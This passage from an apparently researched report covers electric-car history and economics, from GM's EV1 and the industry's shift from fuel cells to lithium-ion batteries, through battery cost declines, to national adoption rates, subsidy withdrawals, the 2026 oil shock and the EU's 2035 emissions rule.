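Toyota also leased an electric car with a nickel-metal hydride battery, a version of its RAV4, but it let many drivers buy theirs. Nearly 500 were still in use in 2012. GM could probably have found a way to let its drivers keep their cars too.

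Eisler argues, based on the papers of two people who worked closely with GM on the battery, that Jack Smith, who became chief executive in 1992, used the EV1 to undermine California's rule. In his account, GM would build a small number of sophisticated, expensive cars to show regulators that battery-electric cars were impractical. GM also formed a joint venture with Ovonic that gave GM control over how the battery went into production, but it left Ovonic largely on its own to reduce the cost. In 2000 GM sold its share of the venture to the oil company Texaco.

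The papers belonged to Stanford Ovshinsky, Ovonic's founder, and Robert Stempel, who joined Ovshinsky after GM removed him as chief executive. Both had reason to think badly of GM's leaders, but Eisler's account fits the company's actions well. In February 1994 a GM executive presented a plan to use the Impact as a test vehicle, first for hybrids and later for hydrogen fuel cells.

GM may well have both wanted the rule to fail and been right that the EV1 could not make money. Its motives can't explain why Toyota, Honda, Ford and Chrysler all gave up on battery-electric cars at about the same time. They too had lobbied against the rule, but any of them could have taken the market from GM if the cars had been profitable.

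### The bet on hydrogen

Carmakers told California's regulators that fuel cells would eventually be a better answer than batteries, and asked for smaller quotas and later deadlines in the meantime. A fuel cell combines hydrogen with oxygen from the air to make electricity for the motor, and its only exhaust is water.

Fuel-cell cars were attractive because they would work much like gasoline cars: they could travel a long way on a tank of hydrogen and refuel in minutes. Around 2005 the prevailing view was that fuel cells would power most cars and that batteries would be useful mainly in small cars for short trips.

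In *Global Coordination Challenges in the Transition to Clean Technology*, Dugoua and Dumas (2023) investigated why the industry eventually chose batteries. They collected the patents of 71 carmakers and their suppliers, records of who supplied whom, and data on what governments were funding. Carmakers' fuel-cell patents rose quickly until 2004 and were falling sharply a few years later, while battery patents surged around 2008. Nearly all the major carmakers switched from fuel cells to batteries within about five years of one another.

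Dugoua and Dumas describe the choice of technology as a coordination game, in which each company's best option depends on what the others choose. If one carmaker develops fuel-cell cars while the rest develop battery-electric ones, few energy companies will build hydrogen stations for it, and its parts will stay expensive because suppliers have only one customer. Until a carmaker knows what the others will do, its safest choice is to keep selling gasoline cars. Carmakers also couldn't easily settle on different technologies in different countries, because they sell worldwide and share many suppliers.

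Governments didn't solve the problem. Before 2010 their plans favored different technologies, and public spending on fuel cells tended to follow carmakers' patents. Policy seems to have mattered somewhat more for batteries. Companies that sold more cars in countries with a battery strategy focused more on battery patents the following year.

The decisive improvements in batteries came from electronics companies, which had spent years developing them for laptops and phones. The car industry accounted for only 5% to 15% of battery patents. Between 2008 and 2013 carmakers brought in new suppliers that already had this expertise. Fuel cells had no comparable outside help, and the car industry's share of fuel-cell patents peaked at nearly 35%. The estimated cost of a fuel cell also fell, from about $3,000 per kilowatt to $53, but few companies were working on ways to produce and distribute the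 hydrogen.

The study is convincing about where the better batteries came from, but less convincing in its claim that electric cars were delayed by uncertainty over whether batteries or fuel cells would win. Dugoua and Dumas point out that investment in cars and chargers took off only after governments and carmakers had agreed on batteries, around 2010. But batteries had only recently become good enough, so carmakers might have waited just as long even if fuel cells had never existed. Each company could also have switched because lithium-ion cells had improved, with little regard for what its competitors were doing.

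### Six ways out of lock-in

In September 1996, three months before the first EV1 leases, Cowan and Hulten published a list of six developments that can help a market escape lock-in. *The Implications of Potential "Lock-In" in Markets for Renewable Energy* (Cowan and Kline, 1996) explains each in more detail. The table applies the list to cars at the time.

| Way out | Situation in 1996 | Strength |
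|---|---|---|
| A crisis in the existing technology | Oil was cheap and gasoline cars were getting cleaner | Absent |
| Regulation | California had just dropped its quotas until 2003 | Weakened |
| A technical breakthrough | Nickel-metal hydride batteries offered enough range for many drivers, but at a very high price | Incomplete |
| Changed tastes | Some drivers wanted clean cars, but the average new American car was becoming heavier and more powerful | Weak |
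| Niche markets | Electric vehicles had a few steady uses, such as milk delivery and golf | Present, but not growing into a car market |
| New scientific results | Evidence on climate change was mounting, but American law didn't limit carbon dioxide from cars | Present, with little effect |

Niche markets had existed for decades without leading to a better electric car. Cowan and Kline say a niche helps only if its users press for improvements and its producers look for new customers and outside ideas. Most electric vehicles sold in Europe at the time went to local governments. A milk float's lead-acid battery was good enough for its daily round, so a dairy had little reason to pay for a better one.

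The battery's limits also weakened some of the other ways electric cars could have returned. California could order companies to sell them, but it was hard to insist when a battery pack might cost $15,000 and need replacing. Changing tastes couldn't help much either when even people who cared about clean air had to accept a two-seater with a short range.

David Kirsch suggested in 2000 that carmakers used the promise of a super battery to put off electric cars indefinitely. That is plausible, and larger orders would probably have made batteries cheaper. But Ovonic wanted to sell as many batteries as it could, and its batteries still cost far more than the target price. More enthusiasm from GM seems unlikely to have cut the price fortyfold in time for the 1998 quota.

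Cowan and Hulten were pessimistic about a rapid move away from gasoline. But they thought regulation might create enough niche markets for electric cars to start benefiting from increasing returns and then become a visible part of the market.

"Escaping Lock-in: The Case of the Electric Vehicle" (1996) correctly predicted that electric cars would be slow to replace gasoline cars. The Nissan Leaf didn't arrive until 14 years later, and sales of cars with only an engine kept growing until 2017. But the paper gave no date for the change, so its forecast would have looked just as good if electric cars had taken another 50 years. The lithium-ion cell, which made the change possible, was already on sale in 1996, but for consumer electronics.

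Even much later, it was hard to tell how close the shift to electric cars was. One year before sales of engine-only cars peaked, Dijk (2016) still judged the market for fully electric cars too small to displace the combustion engine.

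## What changed in batteries, and who paid for it?

Lithium-ion cells became more than 99% cheaper between 1991 and 2024, and people buying video cameras, laptops and phones paid for much of the early progress. bne IntelliNews' *Battery costs have declined by 99% in the last three decades* (2026) puts the average price, adjusted for inflation, at $9,200 per kilowatt-hour in 1991 and $78 in 2024. Its figures come from Our World in Data's *The price of lithium-ion batteries has fallen by 99% since 1991* (2026). Electronics companies had been buying the cells for more than fifteen years before carmakers began using them in large numbers.

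### How a lithium-ion cell works

A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes, and both can hold lithium in gaps in their structure. The anode is usually graphite on copper foil, and the cathode is a metal compound, such as lithium cobalt oxide, on aluminum foil. A thin, porous plastic sheet called the separator keeps the electrodes from touching. To make the common cylindrical cell, the manufacturer rolls these layers tightly, slides them into a metal can and fills the remaining space with a liquid electrolyte.

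Charging pulls lithium ions out of the cathode and into the graphite. When the cell powers a device, the ions travel back through the liquid to the cathode. Electrons can't pass through the liquid, so they flow through the device as electric current. The electrodes mostly keep their structure as the lithium comes and goes, so the cell can repeat the process many hundreds of times.

The energy in a cell is the charge it can deliver multiplied by its voltage. A lithium-ion cell gives about 3.6 volts, compared with 2 for lead-acid and 1.2 for nickel-metal hydride. Lead-acid and nickel batteries contain water, which breaks down into hydrogen and oxygen if the voltage gets too high. Lithium-ion cells use organic solvents, which withstand higher voltages but can catch fire.

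Lithium is also the lightest metal. A lead atom weighs about 30 times as much as a lithium atom and gives up two electrons instead of one, so lead is about 15 times heavier for the same charge. The advantage is smaller for a whole cell because the graphite and metal oxide weigh far more than the lithium they hold. Even so, the best cells today store nearly five times as much energy per kilogram as the EV1's nickel-metal hydride pack.

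### The first customers

An oil company, a university and a chemical company made the basic inventions. Whittingham's battery at Exxon tended to catch fire because its anode contained lithium metal, which during charging can grow needles that pierce the separator. In 1980 John Goodenough's group at Oxford showed that lithium cobalt oxide made a good cathode, and in 1985 Akira Yoshino of the Japanese company Asahi Kasei combined it with a carbon anode, so the cell no longer needed lithium metal. Sony's 1991 cells used this design, and the company put them in its video cameras.

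Electronics buyers could afford lithium-ion cells because they needed so few of them. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) gives an average price of $2,140 per kilowatt-hour for cylindrical cells between 1995 and 2000. At that price, the cells for a 50-watt-hour laptop battery cost $107, which was acceptable in a computer that cost a couple of thousand dollars. The cells for a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery would have cost $128,400.

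People who carried their devices also had good reason to pay for lighter ones that ran longer between charges. Electronics companies therefore kept asking for better cells, while the dairies and golf courses were content with lead-acid batteries.

Governments also funded research on lithium-ion batteries for electric vehicles from the early 1990s, often together with battery makers and carmakers. Ziegler and colleagues don't separate public from private research spending, so we can't tell from their study how much of the progress taxpayers paid for.

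### Where the savings came from

To find out which improvements had made the cells cheaper, Ziegler and colleagues compared a typical cylindrical cell from 1995–2000 with one from 2010–2015. Both were 18650 cells, 18 millimeters wide and 65 long, designed to hold as much energy as possible. The estimated manufacturing cost fell from $810 to $210 per kilowatt-hour in 2018 dollars.

The researchers wrote the cost as an equation with twelve parts, such as the cathode material, the separator and the can. Each part's cost is roughly the amount of material times its price, divided by the fraction that isn't wasted in manufacturing. They divided the total by the energy the cell holds. To fill in the numbers, they collected about 15,000 data points from some 280 sources, including reports by people who had cut cells open and weighed the contents.

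Many things changed at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. The can and its fittings illustrate how the researchers dealt with this. These parts cost $0.56 per cell in the first period and $0.47 in the second, while the energy in a cell rose from about 5.3 to 10.9 watt-hours. Their cost per kilowatt-hour therefore fell by $64, from about $107 to $43, partly because the parts got cheaper and partly because each cell held more energy.

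The method gives each change a share according to its size on a logarithmic scale:

Saving from one change = *L* × ln(ratio of the change), where *L* = (*C*₁ − *C*₂) / ln(*C*₁/*C*₂)

Here *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the hardware costs of $107 and $43, and *L* is a kind of average of the two, about $71. The cost of the parts fell in the ratio 0.559 to 0.469, whose logarithm is 0.176, so cheaper parts saved about $12. The energy per usable cell rose by a factor of 2.08, whose logarithm is 0.73, so the extra energy per cell saved about $52. Together, these savings account for the $64 drop in hardware cost.

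Doing this for every part of the cell gives these results. Each dollar amount is the study's percentage multiplied by the total fall of $600.

| Change | Share of the cost decline | Saving per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| More charge in the same size of cell | 38% | $228 |
| Cheaper cathode materials | 18% | $108 |
| Other cheaper materials and parts | 21% | $126 |
| Lower non-material costs, such as labor and equipment | 14% | $84 |
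| Using more of the charge already in the cathode | 9.5% | $57 |
| Less waste in manufacturing | 2% | $12 |
| Larger foils, which added to the cost | −2.5% | −$15 |

Manufacturers fitted more charge into each cell in several ways. Better cathode materials held nearly 30% more charge per gram. Thinner foils and separators left more room for material that stores energy. Manufacturers also cut the anode's spare capacity from about 40% to 7%. The anode needs some spare capacity because lithium that doesn't fit in the graphite can build up as metal. With these changes, a 60-kilowatt-hour battery that would have taken about 11,400 cells in the late 1990s took about 5,500 in the early 2010s.

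The price of cathode material fell from $87 to $40 per kilogram, partly because manufacturers replaced some of the expensive cobalt with nickel, manganese and aluminum.

Of the three largest estimates, the one for non-material costs is the least certain. It ranges from 1% to 26% depending on which data the researchers used, while the share for charge density stays between 34% and 43%.

### Was it research or mass production?

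Ziegler and colleagues also broke down the savings by cause, attributing 54% to research and development, 30% to economies of scale and only 2% to learning by doing, meaning improvements from routine production. The remaining 14% includes changes in metal prices and savings they couldn't assign. Chemistry and materials science account for more than 90% of the research share, or about half of the total savings.

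Some of this sorting required judgment. The researchers couldn't tell why cathode material had become cheaper, for instance, so they split that saving equally among research, scale and other causes. When they tried more extreme splits, research still accounted for the largest share in nearly every case. The tiny share credited to learning by doing is less meaningful, because they counted experiments on small trial production lines as research.

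Battery prices have fallen as total production has grown, but patents and time increased along with production, so the correlation doesn't prove that production caused the decline. Many people explain the decline by a learning curve, in which each doubling of total production cuts the price by a fixed percentage. Ritchie, in *Electric vehicle batteries would have cost as much as a million dollars*, puts this at about 19% and credits mostly the experience of building and using more batteries. Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, found that prices also closely fit a decline of 13% a year, and fell by about 40% with each doubling of patents.

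The cost equation is better evidence because it links the savings to physical changes in the cell. It supports the view that factories alone couldn't have made the old cell cheap enough. But it doesn't show that research would have succeeded without customers, since companies had a strong reason to improve cells only while people were buying them. Laptop and phone buyers probably paid for much of the research through the price of their devices.

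The study also ends in 2015, before electric cars were a mass market. Ziegler and colleagues argue that later savings would hardly change their conclusions, because the earlier ones were so much larger in dollars. That is true of the total fall in cost per kilowatt-hour since the 1990s, but it understates how much the later savings mattered to cars. The average cell price fell from about $270 per kilowatt-hour in 2015 to $78 in 2024, which saves more than $11,000 on the cells for a 60-kilowatt-hour battery. Economies of scale may have contributed more in those years, as they did for solar panels once that industry had grown.

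### From laptops to cars

The first Tesla, the 2008 Roadster, ran on 6,831 cells of the 18650 size, the kind that laptops used. Tesla could buy them from an industry that already made them in huge numbers, so it didn't have to wait for anyone to develop a battery for cars. But it had to build a pack that kept thousands of small cells cool and stopped a fire in one from spreading.

Battery makers soon developed cells specifically for cars. Japanese government figures list car batteries separately from 2012 on, and according to Ziegler and Trancik, they show that the price of car cells fell much faster than that of most other cells until 2015. Car cells started at a higher price, but carmakers also had different needs. They could use a bulkier battery if it was cheap, because a car's large floor has room for one, while a phone has almost no spare room.

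This made lithium iron phosphate (LFP) attractive. Goodenough's laboratory, by then at the University of Texas, described it as a cathode material in 1997. It contains no nickel or cobalt, is less likely to catch fire and withstands more charging cycles. Its lower energy density made it a poor choice for phones, and Ziegler and colleagues left it out of their analysis for the same reason. Unlike most earlier improvements, LFP made batteries cheaper by giving up some energy density in exchange for cheaper materials.

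Chinese companies made LFP the standard low-cost battery. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), a summary of its yearly price survey, reports that Chinese producers meet nearly all of the world's demand for LFP batteries. Across all uses, LFP packs cost an average of $81 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, compared with $128 for packs with nickel-based cathodes. At those averages, a 60-kilowatt-hour LFP pack costs $2,820 less.

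China has also built far more battery factories than it needs. In *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*, BloombergNEF's McKerracher reports that China produced about 557 gigawatt-hours of cells for stationary storage, such as grid backup, in 2025, more than twice what the whole world installed. Competition between these factories pushed down prices, so manufacturers and their investors have probably paid for some of the drop. McKerracher thinks this explains only part of the decline, because profit margins dipped only slightly in the first half of 2025 and batteries had become cheaper to make.

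### The price of a car's battery

A complete pack costs more than its cells because it also includes a case, cooling and electronics. BloombergNEF's average pack price fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, a 93% drop after inflation. Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that it then rose to $117 in 2026, the second increase since the survey began. The table shows what a 60-kilowatt-hour pack would cost at each price.

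| | Price per kWh | 60 kWh pack |
|---|---|---|
| World average, 2010 | $1,474 | $88,440 |
| World average, 2025 | $108 | $6,480 |
| World average, 2026 | $117 | $7,020 |
| Electric cars only, 2026 | $104 | $6,240 |
| China, 2026 | $88 | $5,280 |
| Europe, 2026 | $130 | $7,800 |
| North America, 2026 | $145 | $8,700 |

The regional figures cover all uses of batteries, not only cars. BloombergNEF reports the rise from $108 to $117 as 5%, not 8%, because it adjusts for inflation. The 2025 price was $111 in 2026 dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026).

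Pack prices for electric cars rose by only 2%. Most of the increase came from stationary storage, where strong demand raised prices by 23%. Tariffs and a shift to local production made batteries 16% more expensive in North America, and China introduced a tax on lithium-ion batteries and reduced its tax rebates for exporters. EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025) reported that BloombergNEF had expected prices to fall to $105 in 2026. BloombergNEF still expects prices to fall over the longer term, though more slowly than before.

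A driver can recover the cost of an electric car's battery by spending less on energy. Woo and Magee (2018), in *Forecasting the value of battery electric vehicles compared to internal combustion engine*, calculated a year's energy costs for an American who drives 13,500 miles. Gasoline for a 2016 Honda Civic cost $779, and electricity for a 2016 Nissan Leaf cost $379. At a saving of $400 a year, a driver would need about 16 years to recover the $6,480 cost of the 2025 pack. With the higher gasoline prices of 2013 and that year's less efficient Civic, the saving was $955 a year, and the driver would need about 7 years. Recovering the cost of the 2010 pack would have taken between 93 and 221 years.

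An electric car also doesn't need an engine, a gearbox or an exhaust system, though it does need a motor and power electronics. Carmakers rarely publish what these parts cost them. If the owner saves $400 a year for 12 years, or $4,800, the $6,480 pack would pay for itself if the parts an electric car leaves out cost at least $1,680 more than the ones it adds. That is plausible for an ordinary car. For the 2010 pack, the difference would have to be more than $83,000, over four times the price of a new Civic.

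The prices of finished cars are a better test. McKerracher reports that in China, where packs averaged $84 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, electric cars were already the same price as gasoline cars in almost every class. They still cost more in Europe and North America, where packs were about 50% more expensive.

### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Someone who knew the price trend in 2005 or 2010 could have predicted roughly when batteries would become cheap enough for cars, but the trend was hard to establish. Ziegler and Trancik collected 25 different histories of cell prices, with average declines ranging from 4.8% to 23% a year. Some covered only cylindrical cells, which were cheaper than other shapes, and others mixed several types. When Ziegler and Trancik extended the histories that earlier studies had used, the projected dates for cells to reach $75 per kilowatt-hour ranged from 2009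 to 2027.

The price that carmakers needed was clearer, since the American battery consortium already had its target of $150 per kilowatt-hour. Cells cost about $990 per kilowatt-hour in 2000, so a forecaster who expected prices to fall by 13% a year would have predicted $150 around 2014. Cells of all types still averaged about $180 in 2018, so this forecast would have been at least five years too early. Even so, it would have been a far better guide than the industry's bet on fuel cells.

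By 2010 a forecaster could start from the price of complete battery packs. The table shows when packs would have reached $100 per kilowatt-hour, a common rule of thumb for competing with gasoline, at different rates of price decline. The slowest and fastest rates come from the price histories used in earlier studies.

| Decline per year from 2010 | Pack price in 2025 | Year it reaches $100 |
|---|---|---|
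| 8.8% (slowest) | about $370 | 2039 |
| 13% (long-run rate for cells) | about $180 | 2029 |
| 29% (fastest) | about $9 | 2018 |
| 16% (what happened) | $108 | 2024 for battery-electric cars; not yet for all packs |

The long-run rate again gives a reasonable answer, though this time it is about five years too late for cars. But these calculations benefit from hindsight, because Ziegler and Trancik estimated the 13% rate from data up to 2016. A forecaster in 2010 had less data, and prices had stopped falling for a time around 2008.

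If each doubling of total battery production cuts the price by about 20%, halving the price takes about three doublings, or an eightfold increase in total production. A forecaster using this learning curve would therefore also have had to predict how many electric cars people would buy, which depended on the price of batteries.

Even a fairly good battery forecast could lead to the wrong conclusion about cars. In 2018 Woo and Magee assumed that packs cost $300 per kilowatt-hour in 2016 and would improve by 10% a year. That implies about $120 in 2025, or roughly $160 after inflation. The actual price of packs for battery-electric cars was $99. Woo and Magee concluded that compact electric cars would remain worse value than gasoline cars until well beyond 2050, even if batteries improved 50% faster than they expected.

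Their other assumptions explain why. Woo and Magee valued the driver's time spent charging away from home at $28 an hour and assumed that a full charge for the 2016 Leaf took five hours. This put the cost of waiting at $5,097 a year, more than half the total cost of the car. But fast chargers could already fill most of a Leaf's battery in about half an hour.

They also seem to have overestimated the price of the electric car without its battery. Their figures imply that a compact electric car with no battery would sell for about $25,700, while the comparable gasoline car cost $20,000. With a 25-kilowatt-hour battery, their simulated car would cost about $36,900, but the Leaf they list with a battery of that size sold for $29,010. They kept these assumptions fixed until 2050, so even free batteries wouldn't have made their electric car as cheap to buy as the gasoline one.

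## How far have electric cars displaced gasoline, and how much of that is due to policy?

Electric cars now make up a quarter of new-car sales, but only about a twentieth of the cars on the road. Policy explains much of when and where people adopted them, but sales now depend on it far more in some countries than in others. In China, most battery-electric cars are already cheaper than comparable gasoline cars before any subsidy, while in North America, sales fell sharply when subsidies ended.

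### A quarter of sales, a sixth without an engine

People bought more than 20 million electric cars in 2025, 20% more than the year before, according to the IEA. Battery-electric cars, which have no engine, made up 65% of these sales and about 16% of all new car sales. The rest of the electric cars were plug-in hybrids, which still have an engine.

Sales of cars powered only by a combustion engine do not return to their 2017 peak in any of the IEA's scenarios. Some of the buyers who gave up these cars switched to conventional hybrids rather than electric cars.

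The electric share of all cars on the road will be slow to catch up with the electric share of new sales. pv magazine Australia, citing the IEA, puts the number of electric cars worldwide at nearly 80 million. If that is 5% of the total, the world has roughly 1.6 billion cars. People buy a little over 80 million new cars a year, so replacing them all would take about twenty years. Even if every new car from now on were battery-electric, about half of the cars on the road would still have combustion engines ten years later.

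Norway is the furthest ahead, but only a little over a third of its cars are electric. In China, 13% of cars are electric, or about 44 million.

About eight in ten European car buyers buy second-hand, so they also have to wait for someone else to sell an electric car before they can buy one. Electric cars made up only about 4% of used-car sales in five large European markets in 2025. Used battery-electric cars there kept about 35% of their original price, compared with 50% for used cars in general. This lowers the price for the second owner but raises the cost of ownership for the first. In China, an estimated 80% of used-car dealers won't accept battery-electric cars that are more than five years old.

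### From Norway to Japan

The IEA's figures for 2025 show how much countries differ. The right-hand column gives only the main policies.

| | Electric share of new cars | Main support or rules in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 97% | Large tax exemptions for battery-electric cars |
| China | almost 55% | Exemption from a 10% purchase tax |
| Vietnam | nearly 40% | No registration fee for battery-electric cars |
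| Europe | 28% | EU emission limits; tax breaks and subsidies in many countries |
| Thailand | nearly 25% | Purchase subsidies and lower taxes |
| United States | about 10% | Tax credit of up to $7,500 until the end of September |
| Japan | under 3% | Purchase subsidies |

Tax exemptions account for much of Norway's success. Buyers of battery-electric cars paid no value-added tax on roughly the first $47,000 of the price, and they avoided most of the registration tax that buyers of gasoline cars paid. The government reduced the value-added tax exemption in 2026 and plans to end it in 2028. Until then, because taxes make gasoline cars much more expensive, Norway's sales can't show what people would choose if the government taxed both kinds equally.

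Japan also subsidizes electric cars, but with little effect. The IEA points to Japanese carmakers' long focus on hybrids as one reason. Hybrids made up about a third of sales there in 2025, and they seem to have helped keep gasoline engines in use. Many people also live in apartments without private parking, so they can't easily charge at home.

Price matters more in China than elsewhere. Nearly 70% of the battery-electric cars sold there in 2025 were cheaper than their gasoline equivalents before government incentives, up from around 50% in 2021. Small gasoline cars have almost disappeared from the new-car market. Medium-sized electric cars still cost somewhat more than gasoline ones, and they had a smaller share of their segment, just over 40%. In Germany, the average battery-electric car cost about 20% more than a gasoline car, and in the United States, a battery-electric SUV cost nearly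 25% more than a gasoline one.

### How much governments pay

Governments spent about $60 billion on subsidies and tax breaks for electric cars in 2025, or a little under $3,000 per car. This was just under 7% of all spending on electric cars, down from more than 12% in 2019.

The 7% is an average, and support varies widely between countries. Norway, Denmark and Turkey accounted for less than 15% of electric car sales in Europe's 15 largest markets but more than 75% of the government support. The figure excludes policies that don't cost the government money at the time of sale, such as emission rules, which push carmakers to cut the price of electric cars and recover the money from buyers of other models. It also excludes earlier support for battery and car factories. The IEA attributes China's lead partly to decades of industrial policy, and Chinese carmakers' production costs are now about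 35% lower than those of carmakers in advanced economies.

### What happened when support ended

A better test of dependence is what buyers did when governments withdrew support.

| Change | Electric car sales afterwards |
|---|---|
| New Zealand ended its Clean Car Discount | Fell 70% in 2024, then stabilized in 2025 |
| Canada ended a rebate of up to $3,500 in early 2025 | Fell more than 30% in 2025; share down from nearly 17% to 11% |
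| The United States ended its tax credits in September 2025 | Fell 45% in the last quarter, compared with a year earlier |
| Turkey raised its lowest tax rate for battery-electric cars from 10% to 25% in July 2025 | Dipped for a few months, then recovered by December |
| China halved its purchase-tax exemption in January 2026 | Fell in the first quarter, but the electric share passed 60% in April |

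The 45% fall in American sales is hard to interpret on its own, because people rushed to buy before the credits ended. Sales in the first nine months of 2025 were almost 15% higher than a year earlier. The number of extra cars sold in those months roughly equaled the drop in the last quarter, so early purchases could in principle explain all of it.

Later figures rule that out. In April 2026, seven months after the credits ended, sales of battery-electric cars were still 23% lower than a year earlier and made up only 5.6% of the market, according to Axios' *Global, U.S. EV sales show a tale of two markets* (2026). Lewis (2026), in *Europe's EV sales soar as North America drops 44%*, reports a much larger drop in September, but that figure is less informative because it compares an ordinary month with the final rush before the credits ended in 2025. In October, North American sales were 24%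 higher than a year earlier, but by then the comparison was with the slump that followed the rush. An analyst at the research firm Benchmark Mineral Intelligence said the American market had stabilized at a lower level without recovering, according to AsiaOne's *Global electric vehicle sales return to growth in October* (2026).

In July 2025 Congress also abolished the penalties for carmakers that missed fuel-economy standards, so companies had less reason to offer electric cars at a discount. This and the change to the tax credits probably both reduced sales, but the national figures don't show how much each contributed.

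Germany's setback was less severe. It ended its purchase subsidies in 2023, and the electric share then fell well below its 2022 level of 31%. By 2025 the share was back to around 30%, helped by cheaper models and tax advantages for company cars. Ending the subsidies seems to have delayed the growth of Germany's electric share by about three years.

China's total car sales fell by more than 20% in the first half of 2026, and electric cars gained share mainly because gasoline car sales fell even further. In October, according to AsiaOne, Chinese electric car sales were 12% lower than a year earlier. Youd (2026), in *China's PV retail sales plunge 27% in October*, reports a much larger fall for passenger cars of all types. Chinese buyers were evidently putting off buying cars, but those who did buy one chose electric more often than before, even though the tax break was smaller.

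### Emission rules

European sales followed the emission rules closely. The EU limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sells, and a battery-electric car counts as zero. A company can therefore offset the emissions of its large gasoline cars by selling more electric ones.

The limit did not become stricter between 2021 and 2024, and electric car sales in Europe were roughly flat from 2022. In 2025 the required average fell to 15% below the 2021 level. Carmakers brought out cheaper models, such as the Renault 5 E-Tech, and European electric car sales rose more than 30% to 4.2 million.

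Sales rose this fast even though the EU had softened the rule. According to the European Parliament's *CO2 emissions*, Parliament voted in May 2025 to let companies average their emissions over 2025 to 2027, so a company could miss the target in the first year and make up for it later. Some countries also brought back subsidies. Sales grew by 80% in Spain and 125% in Poland, both of which had subsidized buyers, so the emission limit can't explain all of the growth.

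Britain goes further by setting a quota, much as California tried to do in the 1990s. Zero-emission cars were supposed to make up 28% of new registrations in 2025. Their share reached about 23%, but manufacturers could still comply by borrowing credits from future years. Britain has loosened its quota but, unlike California, has not dropped it, and carmakers now have electric cars that people will buy.

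### Cheap cars from China

Rapid growth in poorer countries looks like the best evidence that electric cars can succeed without much government help. In emerging and developing economies other than China, electric car sales rose by around 80% in 2025 to almost 1.2 million, and about 60% of the cars were Chinese imports. In Mexico sales tripled even though the government brought back import tariffs on electric cars in late 2024. Battery-electric cars there cost almost the same as conventional ones.

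Many of these countries do give tax breaks, however, and some are generous. Southeast Asian governments provided about $6 billion in support for electric cars in 2025, when buyers there bought a little over half a million. That is more than $10,000 per car, over three times the world average. Almost half of the support was import duty that governments waived. Counting this waived duty overstates the real cost, since few people would have imported the cars at the full rate. But the high duties on other imported cars still gave electric ones an advantage.

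Tax breaks don't explain why electric car sales in these countries rose sharply when they did. Vietnam has waived registration fees for battery-electric cars since 2022, but sales more than doubled in 2025, when small models from the local manufacturer VinFast outsold their gasoline rivals. In Thailand, battery-electric cars reached the same average price as gasoline cars in 2024. Tax breaks seem to have worked much better once cheap electric cars were available.

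Several governments are now withdrawing these advantages to encourage local production. Indonesia's import duty exemption ended in December 2025, and Mexico raised its tariff on cars from China and some other countries to 50% in January 2026. If sales keep growing anyway, there will be a much stronger case that electric cars can sell on price alone.

### Do chargers come first?

Electric car owners with a driveway can charge at home, so they, like the first gasoline drivers, don't have to wait for a network of stations. The average battery-electric car can go almost 380 kilometers on a charge, and in many countries people drive only about 40 kilometers a day. Public chargers matter mainly for long trips and for people who can't charge at home.

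Public chargers seem to influence whether people buy electric cars. In *Public charging infrastructure and electric vehicles in Norway* (2022), Schulz and Rode studied 422 Norwegian municipalities and found that ownership of battery-electric cars grew faster once a municipality had public charging. Norway's main tax exemptions applied nationwide, so they can't easily explain why ownership grew faster in some municipalities than in others.

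Cause and effect are still difficult to separate, because a charging company has good reason to build first where it expects many people to buy electric cars, and sales in those places might have grown faster anyway. The result also comes from a country where electric cars were already a bargain, and chargers might do much less where the cars cost too much.

Charging is becoming faster, which reduces one of gasoline's oldest advantages. Carmakers have announced models that charge in under 10 minutes. But fewer than 5% of the electric cars on the road can use chargers more powerful than 250 kilowatts, so most owners will need more than 10 minutes for years to come.

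### The oil shock of 2026

Electric car sales fell to about 3.9 million in the first quarter of 2026, down 8% from a year earlier, mainly because China and the United States had cut their support.

War in the Middle East then disrupted oil supplies and raised fuel prices. At April's oil prices, driving an electric car in the EU saved 35% more on fuel per year than in 2025. Electric car sales in the second quarter were 35% higher than in the first and 4% higher than a year earlier. They reached record levels in 50 countries, according to IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026). In Australia, Brazil, India, South Korea and Vietnam, sales from March to June were roughly double those in the same months of 2025.

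Some of the increase over the first quarter would have happened without the crisis, since many countries had new models and continuing subsidies. But a doubling in five such different countries at once is hard to explain without fuel prices. Buyers also had hundreds of electric models to choose from, unlike in the oil shock of 1973.

With demand weak at home, Chinese manufacturers also more than doubled their electric car exports in the first half of the year. Over a million of the cars they had exported in the previous 18 months had not yet appeared in other countries' sales figures. Some were still at sea, but many were probably waiting for buyers, and sellers may have to cut prices to sell them.

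The IEA forecasts that electric cars will make up 29% of car sales for the whole year, assuming that the number sold grows by around 10%. Benchmark counted 17.5 million sold by the end of October, up only 5%. The share could still come close to 29% because total car sales are falling.

### Europe reconsiders its 2035 deadline

In 2023 the EU decided that new cars must emit no carbon dioxide from 2035, which would effectively end sales of new gasoline and diesel cars. Parliament approved the rule by 340 votes to 279, according to the European Parliament's *Fit for 55*.

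The EU is now likely to weaken this rule. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a 90% cut from the 2021 level, with carmakers offsetting the remaining 10% by using low-carbon steel or cleaner fuels. In October 2026 France and Germany agreed to support the 90% target without the offsets, as Clean Energy Wire's *Critics warn Franco-German EU car emissions deal would weaken domestic carmakers* (2026) reports. On November 4 the Parliament's environment committee voted 48 to 30 for an 87.5% cut. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026) adds that the committee would also count cars that run only on approved renewable or low-carbon fuels as zero-emission. The full Parliament is due to vote in December and must then negotiate with the member states.

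With a cut of 87.5%, about one new car in eight could emit as much as the average new car of 2021 if the rest emitted nothing. Plug-in hybrids emit less, so carmakers could sell more of those. The committee also wants extra credit for small electric cars made in the EU, which would let carmakers sell more cars with engines.

German carmakers argue that they need more time because of Chinese competition and American tariffs. Environmental groups reply that a delay would only help Chinese carmakers. Carmakers would find it harder to abandon electric cars than they did in the 1990s because competitors now sell millions. The IEA still expects electric cars to exceed 90% of European sales in 2035 under the Commission's proposal, though it did not assess the committee's weaker version.

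### What established carmakers have lost

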